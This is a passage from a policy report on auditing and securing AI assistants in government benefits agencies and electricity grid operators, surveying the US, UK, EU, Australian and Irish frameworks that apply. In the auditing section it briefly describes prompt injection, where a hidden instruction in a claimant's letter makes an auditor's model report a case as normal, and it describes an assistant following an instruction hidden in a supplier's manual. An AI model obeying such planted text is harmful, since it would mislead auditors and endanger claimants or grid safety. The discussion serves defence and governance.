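These findings mostly concern whether governments had controls, records and enough staff. They include much less evidence on how often an AI assistant would resist a malicious letter. That emphasis makes sense when nine systems in ten lack an authorisation, but once the basic controls exist, agencies will need more tests of whether they work.

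### Independent auditors and secretive suppliers

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the benefits agency selects, pays and can replace them. A central audit office could instead choose the auditor and pay them from a common fund. The auditor also should not have designed the controls, since few people look hard for faults in their own work. The auditor's tools should be independent too. If the auditor reviews the assistant's decisions with the same language model the assistant used to make them, the review may repeat the assistant's errors.

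Independent auditing is of little use without enough staff. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security roles in British central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. A government short of specialists may do better to audit shared suppliers thoroughly and small internal tools only briefly.

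Suppliers may refuse access to protect trade secrets. Participants in the forum behind GAO's 2021 framework wanted outside assessors to receive test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code. GAO's chief data scientist at the time, Taka Ariga, warned that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could use intellectual property as a shield (FedScoop). An agency buying AI has the most power to insist on access before it signs the contract.

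If the supplier still won't hand over the model, the auditor can examine it on the supplier's premises or test it over the internet. Either way, the supplier could show the auditor a better model than the one customers get. The auditor can make this harder by sending test letters through the agency's ordinary account, mixed with realistic made-up claims, so the supplier can't easily tell which requests are tests.

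### When audit access becomes a way in

An auditor who can read the logs, the model and claimants' letters is a valuable target for attackers. If one firm has permanent access to twenty agencies, it becomes another shared supplier, and anyone who steals its credentials may reach all of them. An attacker could also use the firm's draft reports, which list weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

The agency can limit this risk much as it limits the assistant. It can give each auditor their own read-only account that expires after the visit, and have them work on the agency's machines so that records don't leave the building. Most tests need only made-up claimants. Where the auditor has to see real letters, the agency can provide the files for the selected cases and withhold the other two million. The agency should also log the auditors' activity and deposit the log's latest value somewhere the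 audit firm can't change it.

Auditors who use AI face a further problem because the logs contain text from outsiders. If an auditor asks a language model to report anything suspicious in 17,000 letters, a prompt injection in one letter could make the model describe that case as normal. The auditor's model should therefore have no tools or internet access, and people should read the letters it flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

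## Which public security frameworks apply

An agency can find most of the rules that apply to an AI pipeline by asking whether the system belongs to government, whether it uses AI, and whether it supports critical infrastructure (services such as power, water and health whose disruption would seriously harm the public). One system can fall under all three sets of rules, as an AI assistant at a federally owned power company would.

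The documents also differ in how binding they are. A document is binding if a law, a government policy or a signed contract obliges somebody to follow it. Organisations can ignore voluntary guidance, and a draft may still change. The same document can also be binding for some organisations and voluntary for others, as NIST's security controls are for US federal agencies and private companies respectively.

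### Is it a government system?

In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their own systems and those that contractors run for them. National security systems have separate rules. The agency first rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, as low, moderate or high, and the worst rating sets the level of the whole system:

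system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Suppose the benefits agency rates confidentiality and availability as moderate for its claims assistant, but decides that false changes to case files could leave thousands of people unable to pay rent. It would then rate integrity as high, which makes the whole assistant a high-impact system. That level determines a starting set of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which covers areas such as access, logging, suppliers and backups. Staff adapt and assess the controls, and an official decides whether to authorise the system.

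The catalogue applies to any software. It covers the assistant's credentials and logs well, but it doesn't specify how many malicious letters a language model should resist. The law doesn't cover most state and city agencies, which run many American benefits programmes, although federal funding often comes with security conditions.

Other governments reach a similar result in different ways. In Britain, government policy makes GovAssure binding on central departments. In Australia, a protective security policy requires federal bodies to apply the Information Security Manual, a catalogue of controls from the Australian Signals Directorate. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers central government bodies, with exceptions such as national security and policing, but as a directive it takes effect mainly through each country's own law.

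Ireland had not passed that law when NCSC-IE published its 2026 assessment, although the EU's deadline was October 2024. The assessment is a voluntary baseline. It recommends CyFun, a tiered framework built on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NCSC-IE expects CyFun certification to be available in Ireland in 2027. The Irish public bodies surveyed for the assessment asked for more practical help, including a checklist of basic controls and support with buying AI.

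### Does it use AI?

US agencies must also follow White House rules on AI. In April 2025, OMB, the president's budget office, replaced the previous administration's rules on the use of AI with memorandum M-25-21. According to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025), the memorandum puts uses that need extra care into a single "high-impact" category and recasts each agency's chief AI officer as an advocate for AI.

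This category is separate from the security rating. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The claims assistant probably qualifies if caseworkers usually accept its drafts. The agency would then have to test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff and give claimants a way to appeal. These duties would catch many errors, but they mainly address reliability and fairness, so an agency could meet them without simulating an attack on its own system.

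Agencies also had 270 days to update their policies on cyber security and data, among other subjects, and to write a policy on generative AI (GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*). The deadline fell in late December 2025. The US Department of Agriculture had done neither, according to its inspector general's report of May 2026.

Several purchasing rules are also binding. Memorandum M-25-22 covers AI contracts, including rights over government data. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets conditions on accuracy and political neutrality for the language models that agencies buy, but the documentation it requires from suppliers can also help a security assessor.

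White House memorandum M-26-05, a January 2026 memo on software and hardware security, ended a government-wide requirement for software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices. Each agency now decides what evidence to request, so the benefits agency can demand an AI bill of materials but cannot assume that other agencies will.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many federal purchasing contracts, has added terms for AI. They bind only suppliers whose contracts contain them. The terms took effect on 19 October 2026 and include some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued them as a deviation from the normal purchasing regulation. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented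 on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the terms would work in practice.

#### The control overlays

A *control overlay* is a standard catalogue of security controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, a control in SP 800-53 requires regular reviews of users' privileges but lets each organisation choose how often. An overlay for AI agents could set the interval at 30 days and clarify that an agent counts as a user.

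NIST is preparing overlays for five situations:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that ranks claims by risk of fraud
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI

The claims assistant would need the first and third. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence", but it left earlier documents unchanged, so a search for one name may miss documents that use the other. More importantly, the overlays are still at an early stage. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no full public draft of any overlay.

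For the overlays, NIST also plans to draw on its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which it is already replacing, and on draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. Auditors can't yet certify anyone against the outline, though agencies can use it to plan.

#### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other main project in this area starts from the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile ranks these outcomes for a particular setting. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) proposed a profile for AI with three focus areas.

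| Focus area | What it covers | An example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protecting the parts of AI systems | Listing every credential the claims assistant holds |
| Defend | Using AI to improve cyber defence | Having a model sort security alerts |
| Thwart | Resisting attacks that use AI | Preparing for thousands of convincing fake emails |

The separation is useful because an agency with no AI of its own still needs the third area.

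The profile is a preliminary draft. Public comment closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Participants at a January workshop asked for consistent terms, guidance tied to specific risks, and a profile that stays stable over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). The last two requests may conflict, since specific advice about AI goes out of date quickly. NIST allows agencies to use the draft now, but current requirements remain in force until the final version replaces them.

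#### Rules on AI outside the United States

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover AI systems from design to end of life, including the secure disposal of data and models. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but buyers can make it binding by requiring it in a contract. Following it does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

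The AI Act is binding and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits. According to NCSC-IE, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of cyber security throughout their life and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. It exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. An assistant that assesses a claimant's income and housing probably does profile people, so it would probably not be exempt even if it only prepares work for a caseworker.

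The Act applies in stages. Bans on certain uses began in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to sixteen months, to December 2027 at the latest, for uses such as benefits and electricity. An agency should take its deadline from the amended law in the EU's Official Journal.

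### Does it support critical infrastructure?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding cyber security standards for American electricity operators, and a federal regulator approves them. The standards apply to the high-voltage grid, whoever owns it, so a small city utility that only distributes power may not be covered.

The strictest of these standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that sends switching commands would meet that definition, but an assistant that only advises an engineer may not. In the CSIRO grid scenario, however, the harm occurred because an operator accepted bad advice. A rule that depends on direct control could miss an assistant that strongly influences what people do.

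Most American guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several other countries published principles for AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI, decide whether it suits the task, govern and test it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also recommend sending data out from the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system doesn't need persistent access to the network. Like strict permissions, this measure works even if the model follows a malicious instruction.

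In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. It came from an advisory board that lost its members in January 2025, when the department ended its advisory committee appointments. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plans for its own infrastructure guidance and doesn't mention the framework. An operator can still use the framework's list of roles to divide work in a contract, but shouldn't present it as current US policy.

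So far, NIST has only a plan for a profile of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The profile will address needs that matter more in a power station than in an office, such as predictable behaviour, compatibility with old equipment and systems that fail safely. Sheh and Stanley give the example of diagnostic assistants that use AI bills of materials to provide reasons an auditor can trace. The profile should also help operators tell suppliers what they require. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a community that will give feedback.

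Britain has had binding rules for operators of essential services since 2018. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend these rules to companies that manage other organisations' IT, large data centres and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It planned to phase in the new duties through later regulations, so an operator should check which have started. In the EU, NIS2 covers energy, health, transport and several other sectors. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 binds operators in eleven sectors and requires many of them to keep a risk management programme.

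#### When to report an incident

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require many US operators to report incidents to CISA once its final rule takes effect. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although operators may have duties to other bodies.

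| Who reports | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal civilian agencies | One hour after identifying the incident | Binding |
| US critical infrastructure operators under CIRCIA | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Pending |
| UK operators of essential services | 72 hours; new legislation adds a first notice within 24 hours | 72-hour rule binding; new duties phased in |
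| EU organisations under NIS2 | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report within a month | Binding through national law |
| Australian critical infrastructure operators | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Binding |

These rules generally cover incidents that have caused, or could cause, real damage. If an engineer rejects an assistant's advice after noticing that the assistant followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's manual, the grid is unaffected, so the operator may have no duty to report. Other operators with the same assistant would still benefit from a warning, which a voluntary report could provide. Mascellino notes that such reports to CISA can be protected from disclosure.

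### Frameworks and pipeline parts

| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Pipeline parts it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US federal security law and SP 800-53 | Binding on federal agencies | Software, hosting, users, updates |
| M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | Model, users, monitoring |
| M-25-22, M-26-04 and GSA's AI terms | Binding through purchasing | Supplied model, data |
| COSIS control overlays | Draft; outline for one of five uses | Data, model, tools |
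| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Whole pipeline |
| NIST critical infrastructure profile | Concept note | Whole pipeline, with stress on safe failure |
| 2024 Homeland Security framework | Voluntary; doubtful standing | Hosting, model, division of roles |
| Joint guidance on AI data, AI agents and operational technology | Voluntary | Data; tools; links to physical equipment |
| Australian AI supply chain guidance | Voluntary | Supplied model, software |
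| GAO's AI accountability framework | Voluntary | Data, model performance, monitoring |
| NERC standards | Binding on high-voltage grid operators | Hosting, connected equipment, suppliers |
| CIRCIA rule | Pending | Incident reports |
| UK AI code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Data, model, software, updates, disposal |
| GovAssure | Binding on UK departments as policy | Software, hosting, users, recovery |
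| UK rules for essential services | Binding; extension phased in | Hosting, suppliers, incident reports |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Software, hosting, suppliers, incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Data, model, users, logs |
| Australia's Information Security Manual | Binding on federal bodies as policy | Software, hosting, users, updates |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Binding on operators | Hosting, suppliers, incident reports |
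| Ireland's 2026 assessment | Voluntary | Whole pipeline |

The binding US documents are strongest where AI pipelines overlap with ordinary IT. US agencies depend mostly on voluntary guidance and drafts for retrieval, hidden behaviour and connected tools. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding security duty for the model itself, but it sets a general requirement and leaves the detail to technical standards.

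### The benefits assistant and an electricity assistant

Suppose a city-owned operator of high-voltage lines buys an assistant like the one in the CSIRO scenario. The technology may be almost identical to the claims assistant's, but the operator's duties in the United States are quite different.

| Question | Claims assistant at a federal agency | Assistant at a city-owned grid operator |
|---|---|---|
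| Who permits it to run? | An official must authorise it | The operator, subject to NERC standards where they apply |
| Do the White House AI rules apply? | Yes, with extra duties if it is high-impact | No |
| Who sets terms for the supplier? | Federal purchasing rules and the agency | Mainly the operator |
| Who must hear about an attack? | CISA, within an hour | Sector bodies now; CISA too if the final CIRCIA rule covers the operator |
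| What must continue if it fails? | Correct payments, with private records protected | Safe power supply |

The city's operator is publicly owned, but not by the federal government, so federal security law does not apply to it. If a federal corporation such as the Tennessee Valley Authority ran the same assistant, it would have to satisfy both federal security law and the grid standards.

The last row affects which safeguards are reasonable. If an official suspects that the claims assistant is changing the wrong files, switching it off for a day delays letters but prevents further harm. A grid operator that suddenly loses an assistant during a storm may make worse decisions. The operator needs engineers who can continue immediately without the assistant, and the assistant should have no role in the protective equipment that cuts power when a line is overloaded.

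The EU's AI Act would treat the benefits assistant as high-risk, and the grid assistant too if it acted as a safety component of the electricity supply. A tool that only drafts maintenance plans might fall outside that definition. Even if both assistants were high-risk, the duties would differ, because the Act requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk benefits system but exempts critical infrastructure systems from that assessment. In Britain, GovAssure would cover the benefits department, while the energy regulator would oversee the grid operator's security.

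### Risk that no single agency owns

Most of these rules apply to a single organisation or system. If twenty agencies share a model, each could have its own authorisation, with complete files, and a flaw in the model could still stop every service. Federal practice also encourages agencies to rely on the same assessment of a shared service, so any mistake in it could affect them all.

Some newer laws deal with part of this problem. NIS2 allows joint EU risk assessments of critical supply chains, and British regulators are to gain the power to designate critical suppliers. Neither measure automatically shows a government how many of its services depend on one AI model, but a central collection of its agencies' AI bills of materials would.

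Suppliers also have fewer duties than their importance suggests. An American agency remains responsible for its system even if the supplier will not explain how it trained the model. Planned rules would require federal contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to report breaches within 72 hours and adopt NIST security standards. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that these rules were close to completion. Because the rules depend on the type of information a contractor holds, they might not apply to a model supplier that never receives such data.

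Official guidance also lags well behind the use of AI. Agencies already report thousands of AI uses, but sixteen months after NIST's concept paper for the overlays, they have no finished overlay for them. An agency that waits for the final version may run its assistant for years without AI-specific controls, while one that follows the drafts closely will have to redo some work. It is safer to start with measures that appear in nearly every document and are unlikely to change, such as a complete inventory, narrow permissions and protected logs.

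Overlapping rules, by contrast, can take up time needed to respond to an attack. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that a utility may have to notify several federal agencies of one incident, each with its own deadline and definitions. The people who write these reports are often the ones needed to stop the attack. If four reports take three hours each, a small utility with two security specialists loses six hours of each specialist's time during the worst part of the incident.

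National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside government can judge the result until the final text appears. An organisation can reduce the burden of incident reporting by keeping one record of the facts and filling in each report from it. It can also reuse audit evidence, since a single test of whether the logs resist tampering may satisfy several frameworks.

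### CISA's capacity

CISA connects many of these rules. It can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but its help to states, cities and private operators is mostly voluntary and so depends on having staff to provide it.

Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office (Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The agency planned to hire about 300 people, which would still leave it about a fifth smaller than before, even if nobody else left. In September it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies (Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), but new staff will need time to build up the experience that was lost. Democratic members of Congress have asked GAO to examine how the cuts have affected CISA's work.

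The agency has also reduced its help to infrastructure operators, and Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead it (McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). The cuts probably matter most to organisations such as the city-owned grid operator, because a small utility without the security staff of a large federal department may have relied on CISA for free testing and advice.

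CISA's plan for rebuilding, the "CISA 2030" strategy published in October, has three pillars, "defend, harden, prevail" (Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). It gives the agency a year to review its capabilities and report on progress (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A review could identify which services operators miss most, but it won't provide them during that year.

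CISA's place in AI policy is less clear. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the group had left CISA out, and that experts feared the omission could hinder work with infrastructure operators. The White House's late-November release, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. CISA may have an undisclosed role, but a utility still needs to know whom to call when an AI system goes wrong. If the task force and CISA give different answers, the utility will lose time that fast attackers can use.

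### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The Trump administration prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation. Vice President Vance praised this approach when the White House announced an accord with the industry in September (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There are good security arguments for cooperation. Attack methods change quickly, and a law that required a particular filter in 2025 might now force agencies to buy one that adaptive attacks defeat. Small organisations can also choose the measures that suit them instead of spending their budget on proof of compliance.

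Binding rules can be slow. CISA proposed the CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and less work. By contrast, security agencies from several countries have published joint guidance on data, operational technology and agents since May 2025. Voluntary documents can also be slow; for example, the overlays are unfinished.

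Organisations may also share more if they do not fear punishment. A company that expected a fine for every admission might describe its incidents as narrowly as possible. Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of a law that gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, and said AI makes the need urgent (Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

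The main argument for binding rules is that an organisation does not pay for all the harm its weakness causes. Suppose a safeguard costs one agency £100,000 a year. It reduces the agency's own expected losses by £60,000 and those of each of the nineteen agencies connected to it by £5,000. The total benefit is

£60,000 + 19 × £5,000 = £155,000

The safeguard is worth buying for the government as a whole, but an agency that looks only at its own budget will refuse. A rule or central funding would change that decision, but better advice would not, because the agency already understands its own costs correctly.

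Voluntary guidance also gives the least help to the departments that need it most. A well-run department will probably follow the joint guidance on agents without being ordered to, while one that does not know which AI systems it has may never read it. Suppliers can also advertise the easy parts of a voluntary standard and omit the rest.

Binding rules seem to work better when someone checks compliance independently and can penalise violations. Authorisation to operate was already compulsory at the US Department of Agriculture, but most AI uses there began without it. GovAssure uses outside reviewers to check compliance, and FedRAMP threatens to revoke certifications.

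Governments can make some security measures binding and leave others to guidance. The strongest candidates for binding rules are duties that will still make sense as the technology changes: listing every system with its base model and host, telling customers promptly about a breach, retesting after a model changes, and keeping a working fallback. Methods of filtering letters or scanning for backdoors change too fast and still fail too often for a law to prescribe one, so they fit better in guidance that experts can revise each year.

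An agency can make a voluntary standard such as EN 304 223 binding on a supplier by requiring it in the contract, without waiting for legislation. The contract should specify who will check compliance and which version of the standard applies. Naming the version is especially important for NIST's drafts, because their names have already changed and their contents probably will too.
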